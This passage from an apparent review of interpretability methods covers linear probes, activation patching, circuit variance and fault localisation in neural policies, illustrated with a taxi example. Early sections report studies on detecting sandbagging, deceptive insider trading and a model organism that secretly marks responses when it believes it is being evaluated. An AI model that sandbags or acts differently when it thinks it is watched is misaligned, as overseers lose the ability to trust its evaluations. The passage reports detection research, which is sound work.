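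They also had a language model choose components using descriptions of the examples that activated each one most and least, without any target data. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full probe. The role-play data thus contained a direction that transfers, but fitting a probe to those data alone didn't find it. This evidence comes from one layer of one model, with one source dataset.

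### Ten probes for one concept

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared ten probes for detecting whether a language model recognises a prompt as a test. To have a correct answer for each prompt, they built a model organism, which is a model given a particular property so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its response when it believes it is being evaluated, without discussing this in its reasoning.

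Four of the probes came from contrasting statements, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from the original model's reasoning, using examples where it wrote that it might be facing a test. The table compares the best-performing probe with one of the statement-based probes by their AUROC for predicting the section sign just before the model starts to reason.

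| Source of the probe | Real user chats | Reasoning puzzles | Harmful requests with test-like cues | Agent tasks with hints of a test | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of contrasting statements | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Reasoning that mentions a test or evaluation | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |

A researcher who had only the reasoning puzzles would have chosen the probe built from statements, which does worse than guessing on the other three datasets. Even its score of 0.931 on the puzzles is doubtful, because each puzzle prompt begins with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe can therefore score well by detecting the format. At the start of the model's reasoning, a probe built from the same statements scored 0.427 on the puzzles. The best median is not impressive either, because the 12 neutral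 directions that Donnelly and colleagues used as a baseline had a 95th percentile score of 0.692.

However, when the researchers added the direction from the 16 pairs to the activations on a set of harmful requests, the section sign appeared in 40.8% of responses instead of 5.0%. A direction can therefore change a behaviour without being a good detector of it.

"Recognising an evaluation" covers two kinds of remark that the original model sometimes produced: that a question looked like a test question, and that the user seemed to be testing it. The section sign tended to appear on prompts that had drawn remarks about the question (a correlation of 0.42), but not on those that had drawn remarks about the user (−0.09). On a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the original model produced remarks about the question in 34.5% of cases and never about the user's intent. On the harmful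 requests, it produced remarks about the question in 0.5% of cases and about the user's intent in 14%. If two teams each collected examples from a different one of these benchmarks, they would build probes for different concepts under the same name.

Some probes transfer much better. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests probes on language models fine-tuned to hide one of five concepts. Probes trained under one combination of fine-tuning and prompting often identified the hidden concept under others. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes on an image network were trained on one of two rendered worlds with different visual styles and tested on the other. Their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.381 in one direction and 0.533 in the other, compared with at most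 0.1 for untrained networks.

### What it means when two datasets give two directions

Two datasets for the same concept can give directions with a low cosine even if the network doesn't represent the concept in two ways. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and differences along those others have almost no effect on a probe's scores. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that two sets of images meant to capture an object's orientation gave directions with a cosine of at most 0.20, but this does not by itself show that the network represents orientation in two ways.

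*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a weighted cosine that takes this into account:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. Suppose there are only two activations, with w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the two activations are uncorrelated in the test data, with variances of 1 and 0.01, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.83, so the two probes give similar scores on these data.

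On datasets about truthfulness, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) extends the result to other tasks and proves why the relationship holds. In one of its comparisons, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 6% of the variation.

The weighted cosine contains the covariance of the test data, so whether two directions agree also depends on the dataset. If the second activation in the example also had a variance of 1, the weighted cosine would return to −0.8. If counterexamples vary along a direction in which natural data barely vary, two probes can seem interchangeable on natural data but give different outputs on the counterexamples.

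When the disagreement does affect the scores, it may have one of several causes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a concept may occupy several dimensions, with each dataset revealing the one most prominent in it. Training on both datasets might then recover more of the concept. A probe may also have learned surface features of its own dataset, as seems to have happened with the role-play probe. Or the datasets may be about different concepts, as with the two kinds of remark about tests, and combining them would blur the distinction. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the angle between the directions, so they need to test each probe on the other dataset and look at its errors.

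### The second input in a patching experiment

Activation patching compares two inputs, usually called the clean input and the corrupted input, and both affect the result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the importance of a component e as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

where x is the clean input, x′ is the corrupted one, M_e is the component's activation, and Y is some measure of the output. S is the change in the output when the component takes the value it would have had on the corrupted input and the rest of the input stays the same.

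In the earlier patching example, the clean input is a taxi with five units of fuel and the corrupted input is one with nine, both with a passenger. If Y is the value of neuron C, then A and B together have an importance of −1, and the passenger input, which is the same in both runs, has an importance of 0. If the corrupted input instead has five units of fuel and no passenger, A and B are 0 in both runs, so their importance is 0, and the passenger input's importance is −1. Both results are correct, because patching identifies the components that carry whichever information differs between the two inputs.

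Méloux and colleagues note that results can depend on how the input is corrupted, and cite two studies from 2024. Zhang and Nanda studied metrics and corruption methods for activation patching, and Miller and colleagues studied metrics for evaluating circuits.

Results can also vary between pairs of the same kind. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined whether language models prepare a rhyme before they write the second line of a couplet. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. At the most effective layer of Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. The figure ranged from 40% to 90% across only five pairs, so one or two unusual pairs could have changed the average considerably.

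Their probe results also support using targeted data. In general text, the probes predicted the word eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight places after the line break, probes at the line break did far better. A study limited to general text would have missed that probes could read the rhyme this early. But in the other models they tested, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect, even where probes could read the rhyme there.

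The corrupted input also affects the accuracy of attribution patching, which researchers often use because patching every component separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the gradient. If patching shifts an activation a by δ, the estimated change in the output M is ∇M(a) · δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the main part of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. This error grows with the square of the shift. For example, if M(a) = a² and a starts at 1, a shift of 0.1 changes M by 0.21, and the estimate is 0.2, an error of 0.01. A shift of 1 changes M by 3, and the estimate is 2, so a shift ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large.

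In GPT-2, this error moved an attention head with a known role from 7th in the exact ranking to 27th in the estimated one. Zhang and Wang's proposed correction, which computes the second-order term, removed roughly 78% to 90% of the error for three models under several kinds of corruption, but only 36% to 50% in a harder case where the activations shifted further. A failing state that differs greatly from its passing counterpart is also likely to produce large shifts, so exact patching is safer for such pairs.

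### Circuits that change with the sample

To find a circuit, researchers usually average each component's importance over many pairs of inputs and keep the components with the largest averages. Méloux and colleagues treat this as a statistical estimate of

μ_e = E[ S(e, x, x′) ]

where the average is over the whole population of input pairs. A dataset is a sample from that population, so a different sample may give a different circuit.

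They tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. In one test they resampled the original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and reran the full circuit search on each sample. In others they rephrased the prompts or changed the corruption. Even exact importance scores varied widely between inputs from the same distribution, and the faster approximations added more variation. Nearly every change they tried produced noticeably different circuits.

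A larger sample or a better method can reduce some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from sets of about 10,000. They measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33. Circuits from their new method overlapped at least as much as those from the leading existing method, and often more.

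Differences in wording are harder to fix. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested noun–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts followed several sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Adding prompts from one template would make its circuit more stable, but the circuit still wouldn't apply to the other group. Averaging over all the templates would mix mechanisms that the model doesn't use together. Wu and colleagues doubt that a complete circuit for a task is achievable, because people can phrase the same task in countless ways.

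They are less worried about the fact that a good circuit sometimes gets a terrible score on an individual prompt. They measure unfaithfulness as

U = | 1 − Q_circuit / Q_full |

where Q is the change in the output between the corrupted and the clean input. If the full model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45, U is 0.1. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, U is 5, although the difference is 0.05 in both cases. Pairs that lie just either side of a decision boundary could have this problem, because the output may change very little between them. Researchers who use such pairs should therefore report the absolute difference as well. A later section covers whether circuits found on typical inputs also explain a model's errors.

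### Stating which inputs a claim covers

Several recent papers argue that researchers should say which inputs their findings apply to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends specifying both the behaviour and the input distribution that an explanation covers. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity being estimated, the interventions used, and the conditions under which the conclusion should hold on other data. In their review of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half used wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported, although some of that wording may just be convention. A recurring pattern was generalising from a single input distribution. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an audit of 30 papers, none of which had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

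*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines each patching result as the average of a score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, then calculates the uncertainty in that average. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

For the taxi, the claim "A and B control the decision to refuel" is incomplete. A better claim is that, when the taxi has a passenger and fewer than seven units of fuel, setting A and B to their values at nine units makes the taxi drive on. This claim specifies the states, the intervention and the outcome, so a different result in states with no passenger would not appear to contradict it.

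The proportion of failures in the dataset matters as well. If a fraction p of the states fail, then

average effect = p × (effect in failing states) + (1 − p) × (effect in passing states)

Suppose a component has an effect of 1 in every failing state and 0 in every passing state, and one state in 1,000 fails in natural data. Its average effect is 0.001 in natural data and 0.5 in a dataset with equal numbers of failing and passing states. The component could rank near the bottom in natural data and near the top in the balanced dataset, even if both analyses are correct.

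Results from counterexamples therefore depend on which counterexamples are used, but natural data don't provide a neutral standard either. Neuron 221 seemed to represent something different in Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and novels, though all three are ordinary text. Researchers can sometimes convert an average effect from one population of states to another. For example, a probabilistic model checker can calculate how often a policy visits each state, and researchers can use those frequencies to weight the effects measured in failing and passing states. Fuzzers and adversarial searches don't provide these frequencies, so a finding from the failures they produce needs a separate test on natural data before anyone applies it more widely.

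## How are failing and passing states compared inside a network?

Most of the activations in a failing state have nothing to do with the failure, so researchers compare failing states with passing ones. They can score individual neurons by how often they are active in failures, look for a direction that separates failing from passing states, or copy activations between a failing state and a similar passing one. Copying activations can reveal what contributes to a failure, while the other two methods only reveal what accompanies it. Software engineers had worked out much of the logic behind these comparisons for ordinary programs by the early 2000s.

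### Precedents in software debugging

A model checker's counterexample to a program can be a long list of steps, few of which explain the error. Groce and Visser, in *What Went Wrong*, dealt with this by generating similar runs and comparing them. Their failing set contains only runs that reach the same error from the same place in the code, because a complex program can fail in the same way for unrelated reasons. Their passing set contains runs that go through that place without an error.

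They then compared the runs in three ways. First, they looked for steps that occur in every failing run and in no passing run. Second, they looked for conditions on the variables that differ between the two sets. In a faulty sorting program, for example, after sorting, the first number was never larger than the second in the passing runs but always larger in the failing ones. Third, they found the smallest change in steps that turns a passing run into a failing one.

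Groce and Visser tried this on part of DEOS, an operating system that Honeywell used in small business aircraft. The model checker found an error in 52 seconds and generated 131 variations on it in another 102. Every failing run contained a call that deletes a task, but so did some passing runs, so the call alone couldn't explain the error. The smallest changes were more informative. Inserting two timer events before the call was enough to make a passing run fail, so the deletion caused the error only after a certain amount of time had passed. Working this out from the output took about 15 minutes, while understanding the original counterexample had taken hours, but the researchers already knew the bug by then, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

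Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, changed a program's state while it was running. The GCC compiler crashed on a short program containing "+1.0" and worked when those characters were missing. Zeller paused both runs at the same point in the compiler's code and found 871 differences between their states. An automated search then copied some of the failing run's values into the passing run, let it continue, and checked whether it crashed in the same way. After 44 tests, the search had narrowed them to one difference, an extra node for an addition in the compiler's internal representation. At a later point, closer to the crash, 15 tests reduced 1,224 differences to a single pointer, which created a loop in a structure that should have been a tree.

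Activation patching follows the same logic. Activations correspond to the variables, and a layer (in a language model, a layer and a word position) corresponds to the point in the code. Two limitations that Zeller describes also apply. The method can identify a variable as a cause only if its value differs between the two runs, and it returns one cause even if there are several.

### Scoring single neurons

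The simplest comparison needs only counts. Debugging tools often rank lines of code as suspicious if they run in many failing tests and few passing ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this to neurons, counting a neuron as active when its output exceeds a threshold. One of their formulas, Ochiai, is

score = a_f / √( (a_f + n_f) · (a_f + a_p) )

where a_f is the number of failing states in which the neuron is active, n_f is the number of failing states in which it is inactive, and a_p is the number of passing states in which it is active.

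Suppose a dataset has 20 failing and 180 passing states. A neuron that is active in 18 of the failing states and 20 of the passing ones scores 18/√(20 × 38), or about 0.65. A neuron that is active in all 200 states scores 20/√(20 × 200), or about 0.32. The second neuron is active in more failing states but scores lower because it is also active in every passing state.

The ranking depends on the formula. Another formula, Tarantula, divides the share of failing states in which a neuron is active by the sum of its shares in failing and passing states. A neuron that is active in one failing state and no passing states gets the maximum Tarantula score of 1, but an Ochiai score of only 0.22. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel, often picked the same neurons, while Tarantula picked different ones, especially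 in convolutional networks. Ochiai scores also depend on how many passing states the dataset contains. If there were 1,800 passing states instead of 180, and the neuron were active in the same share of them, its score would fall from 0.65 to 0.27. Researchers therefore can't compare Ochiai scores between datasets with different proportions of failures.

Eniser and colleagues tested their scores on six image classifiers by slightly altering correctly classified images to make the suspicious neurons more active. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, accuracy on the altered images was 20% when they targeted the ten neurons with the highest Ochiai scores and 75% when they targeted ten random neurons. For one network that classifies photographs, the figures were 88% and 91%, so the scores made little difference. The random neurons were spread across the layers much like the suspicious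 ones, so depth alone doesn't explain the larger gap. But this is indirect evidence about the original errors, because altering an image also affects many other neurons, and they didn't test whether switching off the suspicious neurons removed the errors.

The made-up taxi fragment shows how the scores can mislead. Neuron C is active in every state that breaks the fuel-reserve rule, because each has a passenger on board and fewer than seven units of fuel. C would therefore look suspicious, even though it responds to the danger by turning the taxi towards the gas station. Neuron A is 0 in all of these states, so its Ochiai score is 0, but C depends on A, and a neuron can affect the outcome by being inactive.

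### Finding a direction

Networks often spread information over several neurons, as the fragment does with A − B, so researchers also look for directions in activation space. The simplest choice is the difference of means,

d = μ_fail − μ_pass

where μ_fail and μ_pass are the average activations over the failing and the passing states. A logistic probe instead adjusts a weight for each activation until the weighted sum predicts failure as well as possible. The two methods can give quite different directions when activations are correlated.

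Suppose activation 1 is one unit higher on average in failing states, while activation 2 has the same average in both groups. Within each group, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), so it ignores activation 2. But the two activations mostly rise and fall together, and subtracting some of activation 2 removes much of the random variation in activation 1. The direction that best separates the groups is proportional to

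Σ⁻¹ d ∝ (1, −0.8)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. This formula is known as linear discriminant analysis. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, a logistic probe with enough data finds nearly the same direction. Along the difference of means, the groups are 1 apart with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Along (1, −0.8), they are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.88.

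The probe detects failing states better here, but its weights are easy to misread. Activation 2 is the same on average in failing and passing states, although its weight of −0.8 seems to suggest that it is lower in failing ones. The difference of means shows more accurately how the two groups differ, but it also includes differences unrelated to the failure, a problem that a later section discusses.

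Probes also need more care when failures are scarce. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared these methods on 500 positive and 500 negative examples of various behaviours, each with 4,096 activations. Logistic probes and linear discriminant analysis separated the groups with little or no overlap, even where the difference of means left a lot of overlap. However, Braun measured the overlap on the same examples used to train the probes. When there are more activations than examples, some direction can separate almost any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A researcher with 200 failing states should therefore judge a probe only on states that weren't used to train it.

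### Adding a direction to the activations

A direction that separates failing from passing states may have no influence on what the network does. One way to check is to add it to the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In language models, a common version is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the answer. For example, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and one copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The method averages the differences between the activations at that letter,

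s = mean of ( a⁺ − a⁻ )

and then adds a multiple of s to the same layer while the model answers new questions. The vector s is simply the difference of means for the two sets of inputs. For a policy such as the taxi's, a researcher could use passing and failing states in place of the two answers.

Braun tested the method on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. On average, the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but they made it less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

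Vectors were more reliable when the pairs in the training data differed in similar directions, which Braun measured as the average cosine between each pair's difference and s. They were also more reliable when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along s. The average cosine is a useful check for datasets of failures. If half the pairs differ by (1, 0) and the other half by (0, 1), the average difference is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. A taxi that fails for two unrelated reasons could produce such an average, which would describe neither well.

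More data doesn't necessarily solve this. For most behaviours, 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. When Braun added written instructions to the training prompts, ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, but these vectors steered the model no more reliably. Across seven prompt formats, cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors performed about equally well overall. A couple of hundred failing states may therefore be enough to estimate a stable direction, but the researcher still has to count how many individual states it moves the right way. These results come from multiple-choice questions and one older model. Tan and colleagues, whose earlier work Braun builds on, found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in two models.

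### Choosing a step in the failing run

Patching compares individual states, so a researcher must first choose which state of a failing run to use. The state in which the rule breaks is often a poor choice, because the failure may have become unavoidable some time earlier.

Suppose the taxi has a passenger on board and seven units of fuel. The gas station is three moves away, and the passenger's destination is five moves away in another direction. The taxi needs k + 4 units to travel k moves without breaking the reserve rule, so it can safely reach the station but not the destination. The policy drives towards the destination anyway. After one move, the taxi has six units and is four moves from both places, so it no longer has the eight units it needs to reach either safely. The rule does not break until three moves after that, when the taxi is down to three units, but the decision to study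 is the one the policy made when the taxi had seven.

In general, the best state to use is the last one from which failure could have been avoided. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from state s. For a rule that has to hold with probability 1, this is the last state in the run with V(s) = 0. If the rule allows some risk, a researcher can look for the step where V rises most. A model checker can calculate V from its model of the environment, but it has to consider every possible action, not just the ones the policy chooses, which can mean exploring many more states.

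Tools for debugging formal models make a similar distinction. Groce and Visser describe a method by Jin, Ravi and Somenzi that treats a failing run as a game in which the environment tries to force an error and the system tries to avoid it. The method divides the run into "fated" and "free" segments, depending on which side is in control. *Debugging of Behavioural Models with CLEAR* (2019) presents a tool for highlighting the decision points that make a model correct or incorrect.

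Fuzzers have no model for calculating V, but a researcher can restart the simulator from each saved state and let a stronger policy take over. If that policy avoids the crash from step 12 but not from step 13, step 12 is a reasonable choice. The result is only an estimate, since an even better policy might have avoided the crash from step 13.

The mistake may also have come before the last avoidable state. For example, the taxi may have passed the gas station a few moves earlier, when refuelling would have been easy. Zeller argues that in programs, too, a fix anywhere along the chain of causes would have prevented the failure, so a person has to decide which cause to call the error.

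### Constructing a matched control

The failing state then needs a matched control, a passing state that resembles it in everything except the failure. *Explaining Abstract Counterexamples*, by Chaki, Groce and Strichman, builds on a method that finds the passing program execution closest to the counterexample under a distance measure. For the taxi, a researcher could make small changes to the state, run the policy from each new state, and keep the smallest change that makes the policy meet the specification.

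That change may not be useful for patching, though. If the taxi in the example had nine units of fuel instead of seven, it could drive to the destination and arrive with four. The rule would hold, but the network would have made the same choice, so there would be no difference in behaviour to explain. A better control would be a state where the destination is six moves away instead of five, if that made the network send the taxi to the station, which it would reach with four units left. Going to the station is the right choice in both states, but the network makes it only in the second. The control should therefore satisfy the specification and lead the network to choose a different action than in the failing state.

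Patching between a pair of states tests only the effect of what differs between them. The fuel level is the same in both states of this pair, so patching can't locate the neurons that represent it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences for exploring a network and a wide range of differences for confirming a proposed circuit. A researcher could follow this advice by building several controls for each failing state, each changing a different variable.

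Some search methods supply a control along with the failure. A gradient search for a misclassified image usually starts from a correctly classified one, which can serve as the control. MDPFuzz produces each new starting state by adding a little noise to an earlier one, so a starting state that leads to a crash often has a close neighbour that doesn't. The two runs may soon diverge, however, so the match is only reliable near the start. The pairs of states from abstraction refinement can also be used, once a researcher has checked that one passes and the other fails.

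In language models, the two inputs should line up word by word so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, studied how models distinguish expected results from unexpected ones. They paired sentences of equal length, such as two about a student who studied hard for an exam, changing "so" and "able" in one to "yet" and "unable" in the other. Their pairs don't involve failures, but a researcher could match a failing prompt with a control in the same way.

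### Patching in both directions

To patch the failing state, a researcher overwrites some of its activations with those from the control. The effect is easiest to interpret as a change in the action margin m, which is the network's output for the safe action minus its output for the action it wrongly chose. The normalised effect is

E = (m_patched − m_fail) / (m_pass − m_fail)

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and an effect of 1 means it moved the margin to its value in the control. Suppose the margin is −2 in the failing state, +3 in the control and +1 after the patch. The effect is then (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Because the margin is now positive, the taxi also switches to the safe action.

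Bhattacharyya and Wein used the same measure for the difference between a model's outputs for "able" and "unable". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching at the word "so" or "yet" affected the answer mainly in early to middle layers. At the last word of the prompt, patching the output of a layer around the 15th flipped the answer, while patching much earlier layers had little effect. This suggests that the information moves to the end of the prompt partway through the network. The choice of word position in a language model therefore matters as much as the choice of step in a taxi's run.

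A patch can have a high effect without restoring the right behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can improve the difference between two outputs just by damaging the network. In the example, a patch that made all the outputs equal would bring the margin to 0. Its effect would be (0 + 2)/5 = 0.4, even though the outputs would no longer distinguish between the actions. Researchers should therefore record the individual outputs and the chosen action as well as the margin.

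The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, from the failing state into the control. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying activations from the control into the failing run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the control's own activations are necessary for it.

Patching in only one direction can miss neurons that jointly affect a behaviour. Suppose the taxi turns back only if one neuron indicates low fuel and another indicates a distant destination, and both are inactive in the failing state. Copying either neuron's activation from the control into the failing run has no effect because the other neuron is still inactive, but copying either activation from the failing run into the control stops the taxi from turning back. If one active neuron were enough, copying either activation from the control would restore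 the right behaviour in the failing run, but copying just one from the failing run would not change the control's behaviour.

Some networks also have backup components that become active when another component stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A neuron that contributes 1 unit to the margin might therefore seem to contribute only 0.3.

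Patches in later layers need particular caution because those layers already contain the results of earlier computation. In the taxi network, each layer receives information only from the layer before it, so copying a whole layer from the control always reproduces the control's output, with an effect of exactly 1. Only patches that replace part of a layer can show how the network made its decision.

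### Hybrid activations

Replacing only part of a layer may create a combination of activations that no real input produces. Zeller had a similar problem with GCC when the search began by copying about half of the 871 differences into the passing run, and the compiler stopped with an error message about an inconsistent state. Zeller classified such outcomes as "unresolved" instead of as passes or failures, and the search then tried smaller changes. A neural network rarely stops with such an error, because it can calculate an output from almost any activations.

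In the taxi fragment, A is 3 and B is 2 in a run with nine units of fuel, and both are 0 in a run with five. If a researcher copies only A from the first run into the second, A − B becomes 3, although it is never more than 1 for a real fuel level. C falls to 0 and the taxi drives on, just as it did when both neurons were copied. If the researcher copies only B, A − B becomes −2 and C rises to 3, although its normal values are 0 and 1. The researcher could not tell from the taxi's behaviour that either combination of A and B is impossible.

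Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a subtler version of the problem in patches along a single direction. Such a patch changes the activations h only along a unit vector v:

h_patched = h + ( v · h′ − v · h ) v

where h′ contains the activations from the other run. They illustrate it with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

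The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between the first two units. Patching along v from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network normally uses only the third unit, although the patch seems to show that v carries the input. The two runs differ in the first unit, which gives the patch a difference to copy. Because v also includes the second unit, the patch changes that unit too, and this affects the output through a route the network otherwise never uses.

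Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small. Each test sentence names two people, names one of them again as giving something to the other, and stops just before the recipient's name, which the model has to supply. They used an optimiser to find a direction in one layer that would make the model prefer the giver's name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the next set of weights, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to, the removal only lowered the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%.

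In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same removal test to the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal in the small network. The removal leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction would therefore fail the test too. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching along the disputed direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

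The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, which is less than 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, patching along it gives the full output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because only one direction in this small network affects the output, so the test doesn't distinguish them. Without rescaling, the misleading direction does better, with an output of 2.6. The example is therefore too simple to settle whether the test works in larger networks, where many directions affect the output.

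Wu and colleagues also argue that the activations real inputs produce, which all have the form (x, 0, x) in the small network, need not vary only in ways that affect the output. Finding that part of a direction has no effect therefore isn't a sign that something is wrong. Producing a hybrid doesn't prove that a direction is misleading either, because patching along the correct direction, (0, 0, 1), gives (1, 0, 5), which no real input produces. The second unit in (3, 2, 1) is more suspicious, because its value is 2 and every real input gives 0.

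Researchers can look for such signs in failing and passing states too. If patching a direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer that contains it, as in GPT-2, the patch may have opened an unused route or separated two effects that normally cancel out. If the patched taxi tries to drop off its passenger in the middle of the road instead of driving on or turning back, the result is best treated as unresolved. In a system as small as the *COOL-MC* taxi, a researcher can also check how far a patched combination is from the nearest one that any reachable state produces. Matching the failing state closely to its control helps too, because Zeller found that mixed states are less likely to be inconsistent when they stay close to one of the original runs.

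## What has been found inside policies with model-checked and fuzzed states?

Several researchers have examined the internals of policies using states from a model checker or a fuzzer, though some of those states weren't failures. They measured correlations between neurons, disconnected inputs or plotted activations, but did not patch activations between a failing state and a matched control.

### Neurons that rise and fall together

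Gross and Spieker came closest in their co-activation study, in which a model checker collected the taxi states belonging to two properties. They ran each set of states through the policy and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons:

W_ij = corr(A_i, A_j)

Here A_i is the list of neuron i's activations, one for each state. The correlations form a graph whose nodes are the neurons and the network's inputs, such as the fuel level. The weight of each connection is a correlation.

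The made-up taxi fragment, with neurons A = max(0, fuel − 6) and B = max(0, fuel − 7), shows how much such a graph depends on the states used to build it. With one state for each fuel level from 5 to 10, the correlation between A and B is 0.97, so the graph connects them strongly. In states that break the fuel-reserve rule, the taxi has fewer than four units of fuel and both neurons are always 0. Correlation is undefined for constant values, so A and B would be missing from a graph built only from failing states, even though the taxi's decision in those states depends on both being 0.

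Gross and Spieker ranked the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. It gives a neuron a high score if the neuron has strong connections to others with high scores:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σⱼ W_ij · PR(j) / D(j)

N is the number of neurons, D(j) is the total weight of neuron j's connections, and d is usually 0.85. The calculation starts with equal scores and repeats until they stop changing. As written, the formula uses signed correlations, so a neuron whose two correlations are 0.9 and −0.9 has a total weight of 0, which causes a division by zero. The ranking therefore depends on how the software treats negative correlations.

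They also used the Louvain algorithm, which groups the neurons into communities that are more strongly connected internally than to each other. Modularity, which is at most 1, measures how clear this division is.

A second comparison was between the critical and non-critical states among the 206 two-job states. A state counted as critical if the network's scores for its best and worst actions differed by at least 100.

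| Sets of taxi states | Number of states | Hidden layer of the top neuron | Modularity | Overlap between communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing one job / finishing two jobs | 12 / 206 | 1 / 3 | 0.29 / 0.25 | about 97% |
| Critical / non-critical | 22 / 184 | 4 / 3 | 0.25 / 0.23 | about 93% |

The 50 highest-ranked neurons differed between the sets, but the communities were nearly the same. Gross and Spieker conclude that the same regions of the network handle both properties.

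To check the ranking, Gross and Spieker disconnected the highest-ranked inputs and ran the model checker again. For one job, these inputs were the fuel level, the x-coordinate of the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs. Without them, the probability of finishing the job fell from 1 to 0. For two jobs, they were the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs, and the probability fell from 1 to 0.25. They suggest that the taxi was now choosing one of four destinations at random. But the policy is deterministic, and the environment draws the destination at random, so the taxi may instead have driven to the same place every time and been right a quarter of the time.

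### How much the co-activation study shows

The policy satisfies both properties, so these are the states it passes through in ordinary use, each counted once however often the taxi visits it. The study therefore shows that a model checker can supply labelled data for this kind of analysis, but not whether failing states would reveal anything that ordinary ones don't. The two sets also overlap. A taxi that finishes two jobs has to finish the first one, so the larger set should contain most of the smaller one.

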